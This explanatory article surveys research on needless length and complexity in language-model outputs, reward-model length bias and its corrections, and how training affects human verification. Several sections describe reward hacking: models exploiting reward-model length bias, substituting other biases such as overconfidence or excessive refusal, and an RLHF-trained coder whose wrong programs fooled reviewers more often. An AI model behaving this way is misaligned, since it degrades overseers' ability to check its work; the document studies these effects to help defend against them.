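# Needless complexity in AI outputs and human verification

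## Needless complexity and what it does to a human check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write code, proofs and explanations that people then have to check, and they often write more than the task needs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a short Python function with an off-by-one boundary error that could be fixed by changing one line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions, masking of missing values and a routine to resample a curve. Both repairs passed the same five tests, but a reviewer of the longer one has to read 60 new lines instead of one and work out whether any of them changes something that used to work.

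Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 leading models. Among the models whose five attempts all passed the tests, the median repair ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, so the task did not require the longer repairs.

Prose can also be needlessly complex. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several chatbots to name the largest planet in the solar system. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, replied only "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2 gave the same answer and added the diameter in two units, a comparison with Earth, the planet's mass, its composition, the Great Red Spot and a closing summary. The additions were accurate, but they raised the number of claims to check from one to at least six.

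The claim that reviewers miss more errors in long outputs needs its own evidence. Showing that outputs are long, or that reviewers complain about them, is not enough, because a reviewer may complain about sixty lines and still find the mistake.

### Needless and necessary complexity

Needless complexity is length, structure or intricacy that a writer could remove without making the output less correct, less complete or harder to check. An output with no needless complexity is a minimal sufficient solution. It does everything the task requires and contains nothing that could be removed without loss. Borisov and colleagues use nearly the same idea for chatbot replies. Their baseline for each question is the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user, so removing any part of it should make it fail one of those criteria. A reply's excess is its length minus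 the baseline's length, or zero if the reply is shorter than the baseline. If the baseline is "Jupiter", which has seven characters, a reply of 500 characters has an excess of 493.

Measuring needless complexity requires a baseline for the simplest adequate output, because length alone cannot separate padding from content the task requires. People mostly agree on that minimum for questions about capital cities and one-line commands. Where they kept disagreeing, Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped the question, which keeps the measure reliable but also limits it to simpler tasks. Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small bugs in working functions, so they knew in advance that the smallest repair was to reverse those changes. Even so, when an annotator reviewed 100 passing repairs that changed far more than this minimum, 17 of the 96 clear cases turned out to be legitimate alternative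 fixes, so a large repair is usually, but not always, needlessly complex.

In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software is hard to build, Brooks (1987) used Aristotle's terms to divide the difficulty into essence and accidents. A program's essential complexity lies in its concepts (the data, the relationships among the data, and the algorithms), which stay the same however a programmer writes them down. Its accidental complexity comes from the means of expression. Someone writing a payroll program in machine code, for example, has to think about bits and registers that have nothing to do with payroll. High-level languages removed most of that burden, and Brooks reports that most observers credit them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

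Needless complexity is narrower than accidental complexity because it includes only what could have been left out, such as GPT-5.4's curve resampling. The registers were accidental complexity, but a machine-code programmer could not leave them out. Brooks also describes arbitrary complexity that redesigning the program alone cannot remove, because the program has to conform to interfaces other people designed. A 200-line parser for a badly designed file format may be ugly yet contain nothing needless. So even a minimal solution to a hard problem can be long and hard to check.

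### Two scores for code

Line count is a crude measure of intricacy. Two common scores measure the structure of code instead. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For ordinary code, this equals the number of points where the program can branch, plus one. Cognitive complexity, a later score from Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis tools, adds a point for each break in straight top-to-bottom reading and more points when breaks are nested.

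Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, calculates both scores for a small function that sums the prime numbers up to a given maximum. The function tries dividing each number by every smaller number from 2 upwards, and skips to the next number as soon as one divides it exactly.

| Part of the function | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| The function itself | 1 | 0 |
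| Outer loop, over the numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Inner loop, over the divisors | 1 | 2 |
| Test whether the divisor fits | 1 | 3 |
| Jump back to the outer loop | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |

Campbell compares it with a function that turns a number into a word using a flat list of three cases. The second function also has a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but its cognitive complexity is only 1 because a flat list is easy to follow.

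As printed, the prime function has a bug. Its outer loop starts at 1, and the divisor test never runs for 1, so the function treats 1 as a prime. Given a maximum of 10, it returns 18 instead of 17, the sum of 2, 3, 5 and 7. Neither score reflects the bug, nor should it, because the scores measure how tangled code is, and tangled code can be correct. The bug is in the outer loop's starting value, which is outside the tangled part and about the simplest spot in the function.

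### Legibility, checkability and false acceptance

Legibility is how well a person can judge whether an output is correct by reading it. Measuring it requires both accuracy and time, because an accurate check that takes an hour doesn't help someone who has a minute. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school mathematics problem, and recorded how often they were right and how quickly they answered. In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Legibility in this sense concerns only whether the reader can tell if the solution is correct, not how the model arrived at it.

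Checkability is how reliably a given verifier, human or machine, accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues define it by two conditions. Here, c = 1 means that a solution is correct, and v = 1 means that the verifier accepts it.

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful model's solution has c = 1 and v = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem, and for every model of the same family that tries to fool the verifier, c = 0 implies v = 0.

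No real reviewer meets either condition perfectly, so researchers measure rates. The one that matters most for safety is the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect outputs that a checker judges correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures this rate and calls it the "human false positive rate". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's preferences.) The false acceptance rate differs from the share of accepted outputs that are faulty, which also depends on how often the model errs. A reviewer who accepts half of all incorrect outputs does little harm if the model almost never produces one.

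### A reviewer who can read 100 lines

A toy calculation shows how length alone could do damage. The numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose a reviewer can read 100 lines with care and spots an error in those lines 80% of the time. A faulty output has one error, which may sit anywhere. For an output of L lines, the chance of catching it is

d = 0.8 × min(1, 100/L)

A reviewer given 60 lines reads all of them and catches 80% of the errors. Given 400 lines, the same reviewer gets through a quarter of the output and catches 20% of the errors, so the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 80%.

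Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty and the reviewer accepts every correct one. Out of 1,000 short outputs, the reviewer accepts 900 correct ones and 20 faulty ones, so 2.2% of the accepted outputs are wrong. Out of 1,000 long outputs, the reviewer accepts 900 correct ones and 80 faulty ones, so 8.2% are wrong. Without any review, 10% would be wrong, so reviewing the long outputs lowers the error rate only slightly.

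The reviewer could make up for the lost detection by reading all 400 lines, but that would take four times the allotted time. Excess length therefore either makes the review longer or lets more errors through, depending on whether anyone gives the reviewer the extra time.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the error may be anywhere and that the reader cannot tell padding from substance in advance. That is true of the 60-line repair, because nobody knows that the masking of missing values is harmless until they have read it. It is not true of the Jupiter reply, which gives the answer first, so a user who wanted only the planet can stop there. The argument also assumes a single error. If errors increased in proportion to length and the 400-line output had four of them, scattered independently, the chance of catching at least one would be about 59%. Catching one is enough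 to send the output back, though most of the errors would remain undiscovered.

Reviewers do more than read. When Wen and colleagues gave programming students ten minutes to judge a program, the students relied on running it, and in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Whether they catch a fault this way depends far more on whether a test happens to trigger it than on what share of the lines they have read.

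The calculation also counts every line as a burden, though many lines help the reviewer. Tests let a reviewer confirm behavior without tracing it. A good comment records what a block of code is supposed to do, so the reader can check the code against it. A proof without its intermediate steps is shorter, but the reader has to reconstruct them. None of this material is needless, since removing it would make the output harder to check. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail is useful, such as teaching and step-by-step instructions, so that their benchmark does not reward brevity for its own sake.

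Terseness can do as much harm as bloat. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate this with a compact, efficient sorting routine that is hard for a person to follow. It is the kind of code a very capable system might write, though this example is adapted from a textbook algorithm rather than produced by a model. Such code lowers the 80% chance of seeing an error in a line one has read, even though it looks ideal under the toy calculation because all of it fits in the reading budget. A reader can tell bloat from excessive terseness by whether cutting the output or adding to it makes it easier to check.

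AI-generated code can be shorter and simpler than human code without being more secure. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large-scale comparison in Python and Java, found that the AI code was about seven lines shorter on average and structurally simpler, but more often vulnerable to attack.

### How errors get past a reviewer

The toy calculation covers only one of the ways a reviewer can miss an error, which is running out of attention. The error is then in a part the reviewer skimmed or never reached, and more time or a shorter output fixes the problem.

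Structure can hide a fault even from someone who reads every line. The cause may be far from the effect, or a condition may be nested three levels deep, so the reader must remember the outer two to see that the inner one is wrong. Suppose the 60-line repair changes the result for some input that none of the five tests covers. Each line looks reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone follows the data through all of them. Zhu and colleagues warn that a large diff (the record of what changed) can hide regressions that the tests don't cover. A regression is something that used to work and no longer does. Extra time helps the reader somewhat, but rewriting the code with less nesting probably helps more.

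Needless complexity can also make a reviewer trust the code too much. Input checks and careful handling of odd cases look like diligence, so a reviewer who has the time and ability to follow the code reads it less carefully or stops sooner. More time would not help, because the reviewer sees no reason to use it. Wen and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, list verbose answers, along with assertive and flattering ones, among the flawed outputs that people tend to approve.

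A study that compares long outputs with short ones under a time limit cannot separate the effects of attention, structure and trust. Lifting the time limit would test attention. Changing the nesting while keeping the line count fixed would test structure. Adding accurate but irrelevant detail to a wrong answer, and giving readers unlimited time, could test trust.

### Where the excess could come from

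A language model first learns from a huge body of text, and developers then adjust its behavior in post-training. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, current post-training starts with instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests. Developers then tune the model on human preferences and use reinforcement learning on answers that a program can grade.

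*ReSyn* (2026) describes how a model learns from automatically graded answers. In each training cycle, the model receives a question and writes several candidate solutions. A checking program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and an update to the model's parameters makes the rewarded solutions likelier. The program doesn't grade how the model reached its answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about this kind of training, sums up the idea as "check the destination, skip the path". The check may also be incomplete. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing a task's public tests is necessary for a program to be correct but not sufficient. The one-line repair and the 60-line repair both pass their five tests and earn a 1, so the reward doesn't favor the shorter one unless developers add a further term.

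RLHF puts human judgment in the place of the checking program. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, and then train the language model to score highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual form of the fit, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

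P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and an output that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The formula does not include correctness. Wen and colleagues stress that developers want correct answers, but the reward model imitates hurried people's judgments of what looks correct. It picks up the annotators' weaknesses along with their knowledge, including length bias, a tendency to let an output's length affect its rating independently of its quality.

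## Why reward models favour long answers, and how the bias is corrected

The bias toward long answers starts in the human comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence from several preference datasets in which annotators tended to pick the longer of two answers. It cites Findeis and colleagues (2025), who found that a rule favoring the longer answer agreed with 57.1% of the human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between pairs of chatbot replies, and 57.7% in the PRISM dataset. Choosing at random would agree with 50%, so the preference for length is slight.

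Reward models' preference for long answers is partly justified. A longer answer may cover a point that a shorter one omits, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that part of the link between length and score reflects real information. But a comparison records only which answer the rater chose. One rater may choose the longer answer because it is more complete, and another because it looks thorough. Both choices produce the same record, so the data used to train the reward model does not distinguish between the two motives.

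### From a slight lean to a long-winded model

A small example with invented numbers traces what happens next. Suppose raters choose as if each answer had this score:

score = quality + 0.2 × (tokens / 100)

A token is a word or a piece of one. Answer B is worse than answer A by 0.5 points of quality but 400 tokens longer. Its length earns it 0.8, so it leads by 0.3, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

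P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.3) ≈ 0.57

Raters who ignored length would choose B only 38% of the time.

Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters choose the longer answer, B, in 57% of pairs like this one, the best-fitting gap is 0.3 in B's favor. A reward model that scored the pair on quality alone would predict that they choose B 38% of the time, which fits the data worse. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

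Developers then train the language model against these scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which in words is

maximize: average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved during training, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.3 for B multiplies the odds of B over A by e^3, or about 20. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model writes B 95% of the time. If the scores had reflected quality alone, it would write B less than 1% of the time.

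So if raters prefer the longer answer 57% of the time, a model trained to the exact optimum gives the long answer 95% of the time. Real training stops short of that optimum, but it still pushes the model toward longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF dramatically amplified a slight bias toward length in the preference data. Wang, Tian and colleagues add that surface traits such as length are easier to produce than better reasoning, so models learn them first.

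### How much of the early gains was length

Singhal and colleagues, in *A Long Way to Go* (2024), trained chatbots on a reward based only on length. According to DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this reward reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. The improvement was in how helpful the answers looked to whoever compared them, so the extra length may have made the answers more useful, or it may only have impressed the judges.

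Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024) tried to remove the judge's bias towards long answers from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores a model by how often an AI judge prefers its answers to a baseline model's. Their length-controlled version estimates how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. DatologyAI reports that the adjustment raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores of openly released models trained with RLHF dropped the most.

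That is good evidence that the unadjusted AI judge favoured long answers more than human voters do. It is weaker evidence that the adjusted score tracks quality, because human voters also favour long answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in large-scale crowdsourced voting.

### Which way the bias runs now

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and developers have since tried to train the bias away. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models. Four are recent models near the top of the RewardBench2 benchmark, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

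The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, attempted each question 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The chatbot then rewrote the correct answers to average 477 words. A reward model passes a trial if it scores the correct answer higher than the incorrect one. Without a length bias, it should pass equally often with the short and long versions of the correct answer.

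| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model can't do the math, since it picks the correct answer only half the time when the answers are about equally long. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose answers therefore comes from their length. The trials never made the *incorrect* answer the long one. If they had, the same bias would presumably have put the older model's accuracy far below half.

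The four newer models are biased against long answers. Their accuracy falls by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points when the correct answer is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Penalising padding could help human checkers, but in these cases it leads the models to score wrong answers above correct, verbose ones.

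Part of the drop may be justified, because a small chatbot that triples the length of a solution could introduce errors or muddle the argument, and a good reward model should score such a solution lower. The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction, described below, that removes whatever separates verbose answers from concise ones inside the reward model. The correction recovers most of the loss for three of the four newer models, but it would also remove any penalty for clumsy rewriting, so we can't tell from it how much of the drop was bias.

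The results differ again outside math. On RewardBench2, the scores of all four newer models still rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, against 0.61 for the older model. But those figures pool answers to different requests, some of which need long answers, so comparing answers to the same request is fairer. When Fein and colleagues did that on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, the average correlation between score and length was 0.17 for the older model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the newer ones. So the length bias is smaller in recent open reward models, and its direction depends on the model and the task. The models tested have at most 8 billion parameters, and the leading AI companies' internal reward models may behave differently.

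### Graders of single steps, and AI judges

A process reward model grades each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened the steps of math solutions by duplicating text or having a language model reword them, without changing their meaning or correctness. Process reward models consistently scored the longer versions higher.

Zheng and colleagues, following earlier work, score a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Padding that step can therefore raise the whole solution's score, even though that step is the most likely to contain a mistake.

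They also tested the effect on selection. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the process reward model picked one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the picks were right 44.8% of the time before debiasing and 49.2% after, and the debiased picks were 44% shorter. With two weaker models writing the solutions, accuracy on the same problems improved by at most one point, although the chosen solutions again became much shorter. In this setting, much of the length that the reward model had favoured was needless, since selecting shorter solutions did not reduce accuracy.

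Developers also use language models as judges, to rank chatbots and to replace human raters in training. Lamparth and colleagues list several studies that found verbosity bias in such judges, and some of these found that AI judges and people respond differently to length. A correction tuned on human ratings may therefore not work when an AI judge replaces the human raters. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a model trained on AI ratings inherits the judge's blind spots.

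A detailed grading checklist doesn't solve the problem either. In work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) that Lamparth and colleagues describe, checklist items for including something carried 90.2% of the total weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Items for avoiding something showed no such link with length. Judges without the checklist rated the trained model above its starting point only on completeness, and below it on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This result comes from a single training run, but it is plausible that a model would learn to include as much as possible when nearly every item rewards adding something.

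### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction charges for every token:

corrected score = score − λ × (tokens / 100)

In the invented example, λ = 0.2 cancels the bias exactly, and answer B again trails by 0.5. In practice, nobody knows the true size of the bias, and setting λ too high rewards terseness instead of padding. With λ = 0.4, an answer that is *better* by 0.5 and 400 tokens longer would get 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.3 relative to its rival, and lose.

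A single λ also applies equally to all requests, even though a migration plan needs a much longer answer than a question about a capital city. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarize, tested two other ways of suppressing length for all requests: balancing the lengths in the training data, and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on requests where annotators wanted the longer answer.

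Zheng and colleagues included a plain penalty among their baselines for step grading. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH500 it shortened the chosen solutions by 11% and left accuracy at 44.8%. Their full method keeps the penalty but adds a small learned estimator of length-related style:

corrected score = r × s − c × s − α × (tokens)

Here r is the grader's score for a step, s is the estimator's output squeezed between 0 and 1, and c and α are constants. Random noise added to the estimator's input obscures the step's meaning, so the estimator has to rely on cruder signals such as length. Training also pushes the estimator's output to correlate with length and the grader's score to be uncorrelated with it.

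### Regressing length out of the score

Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid guessing λ by estimating it from data. They collect scores for many answers, fit a smooth curve f that predicts the score from length alone, and subtract the prediction:

corrected score = score − f(length)

The correction keeps only the part of the score that length doesn't predict. According to DatologyAI, it raised the average score on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark, by 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with no retraining.

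The method can overcorrect when a reward model compares answers to the same request. Suppose the model scores essays two points higher than one-line answers, and essays are 500 tokens longer. A line fitted to the whole pool would attribute about 0.4 points to every 100 tokens. If 100 extra tokens add only 0.1 points among answers to the same request, subtracting 0.4 leaves −0.3, which turns a mild preference for length into a stronger preference for brevity.

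Lamparth and colleagues had a small language model write 64 answers to each request and let five reward models choose the best, with and without the length correction. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all requests were pooled. But among answers to the same request, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three of the five reward models the correlation went from positive to negative, meaning that shorter answers now tended to score higher.

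On GSM8K the correction erred in the other direction, leaving all five reward models favoring longer answers. This is probably because hard problems have both longer answers and lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downward and subtracting it favors length. Accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the same type of regression caused a larger drop on MATH500, from 44.8% to 39.0%.

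### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues work inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model holds a long list of numbers, h, that represents the answer. The researchers average h over verbose correct answers, average it again over concise ones, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, that difference is a direction p, which points from "concise" to "verbose". They then delete the part of h that lies along p:

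h′ = h − (p · h) p

If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4). The reward model computes its score from h′, so it can no longer use the information p carried. This correction doesn't require retraining the model or choosing a penalty.

In the math trials, debiasing nearly closed the gap between accuracy on verbose and concise answers for most of the newer models, while their accuracy on concise answers stayed about the same. It also removed the older model's preference for length, but that model had no good basis for scoring answers, and debiasing doesn't supply one. Its accuracy was 46.6% on verbose answers and 45.8% on concise ones.

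The method also did better than regression when reward models chose among 64 answers. The average strength of the same-request correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from the older model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of the newer models. In length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, the corrected reward models' choices beat the uncorrected models' choices for four of the five models but lost for AllenAI-Llama-8B, winning 46.2% of the time.

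The comparison with regression needs some caution. *One Bias After Another* and *Reward Bias Substitution* share three authors and report the same figures for the comparison, so it counts as one experiment, run by the people who invented one of the two methods. They also left the regression at its standard strength, as Huang and colleagues had, instead of tuning it for each reward model.

A direction learned on one task may not carry over to another. On RewardBench2, removing the GSM8K direction cut the correlation between the older model's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the same change raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, because it removed a penalty on verbosity that the model had shown in math. Fein and colleagues expected this, and for AlpacaEval they built new directions from the longest and shortest answers to each request.

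### Rescaling rewards within a group

The remaining correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the language model writes a group of answers to each request. Training then makes an answer likelier or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

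Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtracting a length penalty from the reward works badly here. Suppose every answer in a group fails and earns a reward of 0. The penalty leaves the shortest answer with the highest reward, so training makes that answer more likely. The model can keep improving its score by writing less, whether or not it solves the task. In their experiments, the penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

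Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), multiplies instead:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With the chosen value of α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The longer answer therefore needs an original reward about 25% higher to end up with the same reward. A failed answer's reward stays at 0 however short the answer is. Length is measured against the group's average, so answers can be longer without a larger penalty when the request calls for long answers.

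Li and colleagues choose α so that an answer with the group's top reward and average length doesn't end up with a rescaled reward below the group's average. Otherwise, training would discourage a typical good answer. They try several values early in training and keep the largest that meets this condition almost always, for instance in 99.9% of cases.

Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, was trained on requests from Chatbot Arena and tested on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult requests for which an AI judge grades the answers.

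| Qwen3-8B | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Standard training doubled the length, while GR3 reached a slightly higher score with almost no growth. Judging by these scores, the extra 1,165 tokens were needless. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, standard training raised the average length on AlpacaEval from 737 to 1,993 tokens and lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9. GR3 raised the score to 44.1 with 859 tokens. Li and colleagues also report token savings on math and code, where most of the length is reasoning the model writes before its answer.

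The reward model in the chat experiments was Skywork-Llama-8B, which had given verbose answers lower scores in the math trials. Training with it still doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, probably because its scores rise slightly with length on open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval, the correlation between score and length among answers to the same request was 0.13. An auditor could easily dismiss a correlation that small, but Qwen3-8B had thousands of opportunities to exploit it during training.

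GR3 stops answers from getting longer during training, but it doesn't aim for the shortest sufficient answer. The trained model's answers were as long as they were before training, so if the original 1,171 tokens included padding, most of it could still be there.

### Whether the pressure moves elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues object to fixing one bias at a time. A reward model has many weaknesses, and the traits behind them are correlated. Training against a corrected score applies as much optimisation pressure as before, so if length no longer raises the score, the model being trained may shift to another trait that does. They call this reward bias substitution.

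To test it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward per 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four training runs for each value. They then measured accuracy on free-form trivia questions (TriviaQA) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU), and asked the model for the probability that each of its trivia answers was right.

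| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, free-form trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty worked as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But free-form accuracy fell by 15 points, while the model became more confident and its confidence became a less reliable sign of which answers were right. These problems didn't appear without the penalty, so RLHF alone didn't cause them.

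Lamparth and colleagues propose that hedging links a response's length to how confident it sounds. Models tend to write more when they are unsure, adding qualifications and alternatives. Reward models tend to give higher scores to confident wording. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" adds tokens and lowers the score, so a length penalty makes training even more likely to remove it.

The fall in accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only four points, and most of the widening gap between confidence and accuracy came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers didn't test directly whether training had come to rely more on confident wording, and they didn't count refusals. They used one reward model, one language model and one set of training requests. At λ = 4 the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. A heavy penalty may instead have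 damaged the model's free-form answers, and the small rise in confidence may have come with that damage.

Other evidence makes substitution plausible, though its form may vary. Miao and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, retested a similar penalty with other models and found that the remaining problem was excessive refusal, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. A separate audit of Skywork-Llama-8B compared its scores with the judgments of a leading language model. Of 17 traits tested, 10 raised the reward model's scores but made responses worse in the language model's judgment, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Training could exploit such traits once length no longer raises the score.

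### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't be relied on, using a case simple enough to solve exactly. Let the reward be the sum of length, confident tone and real quality, each with a variance of 1, and let the correction remove length. After training, the averages have moved by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

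change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

The correlations are those in the *starting model's* answers. With β = 1, the correction lowers average quality by 0.5 if this model's longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.5), and raises it by 0.5 if they tend to be worse (a correlation of −0.5). If the long answers are the hedged ones, the correction raises confidence. A fixed test collection in which length, quality and confidence are unrelated gives the same results in every case, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer.

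The proof depends on the test answers not coming from the model that developers are about to train. When they do come from that model and β is known, a tester can reweight them to predict the outcome, but the prediction becomes unreliable if training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes. It is safer to train a model against the corrected score, or at least use the score to pick among many samples, and then measure what changed besides length. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. For twelve of them, researchers showed that output quality had improved but didn't track the other biases.

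This objection may not apply to GR3. The damaging penalty in the trivia experiment was additive, the form that Li and colleagues blame for poor results in general. It may have done harm because it rewarded brevity whether or not the answer was right, and a multiplicative correction like GR3's might leave trivia accuracy intact. Li and colleagues' chat results are consistent with that, since scores rose while length stayed flat. But an AI judge gave those scores, and AI judges may favour confident prose as much as reward models do. The results also don't cover stated confidence or factual accuracy. Running GR3 in the trivia experiment would directly test whether it avoids the damage.

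### Shorter answers and the person checking them

These studies measure correlations, ranking accuracy, benchmark scores and token counts, but not whether people catch more errors after debiasing. To test that, researchers could collect wrong answers from two models, one trained with a length correction and one without, and match them by type of mistake. They could then give readers the same limited time with each answer and compare how often readers accepted the wrong answers from each model.

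Shorter, more confident answers could make errors easier or harder for readers to catch. Readers have more time to check each claim in a shorter answer, but a more confident tone may make them less careful. Lamparth and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people were less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive text.

The trivia figures illustrate why accuracy matters too. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the uncorrected model is right 56% of the time, 19% of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. The model trained under the heaviest penalty is right 41% of the time, which raises that share to 30%. To bring it back to 19%, shorter answers would have to cut the checker's false acceptance rate from 30% to about 16%.

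## How training for approval or for correct answers affects readability

Wen and colleagues came closest to running that test. They measured how many wrong outputs people accepted from a model before and after training. The programming half of the study matters most here because they also measured how complicated the code was.

The researchers first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate correct solutions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

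During training, however, a program had to pass only the two easiest tests to be rewarded. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they used this rule to imitate their reviewers, who mostly wrote a few simple tests. The imitation was fairly good, with a correlation of 0.59 between its verdicts and the reviewers'. The correlation was 0.63 between one reviewer and another, and 0.49 between the reviewers and the full set of tests.

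Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own inputs, and didn't know whether the model had written it before or after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
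| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share of correct programs barely changed. The false acceptance rate covers only the roughly 100 problems that both models got wrong, so it doesn't reflect a change in which problems the model failed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, though with so few reviewers the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

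### How the wrong programs got through

After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named routines that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity. Wen and colleagues propose that reviewers struggle to follow such code, so they give up on reading it and rely on a few simple tests. In this account, the programs pass because training rewarded the model for passing simple tests, and the reviewers accept them.

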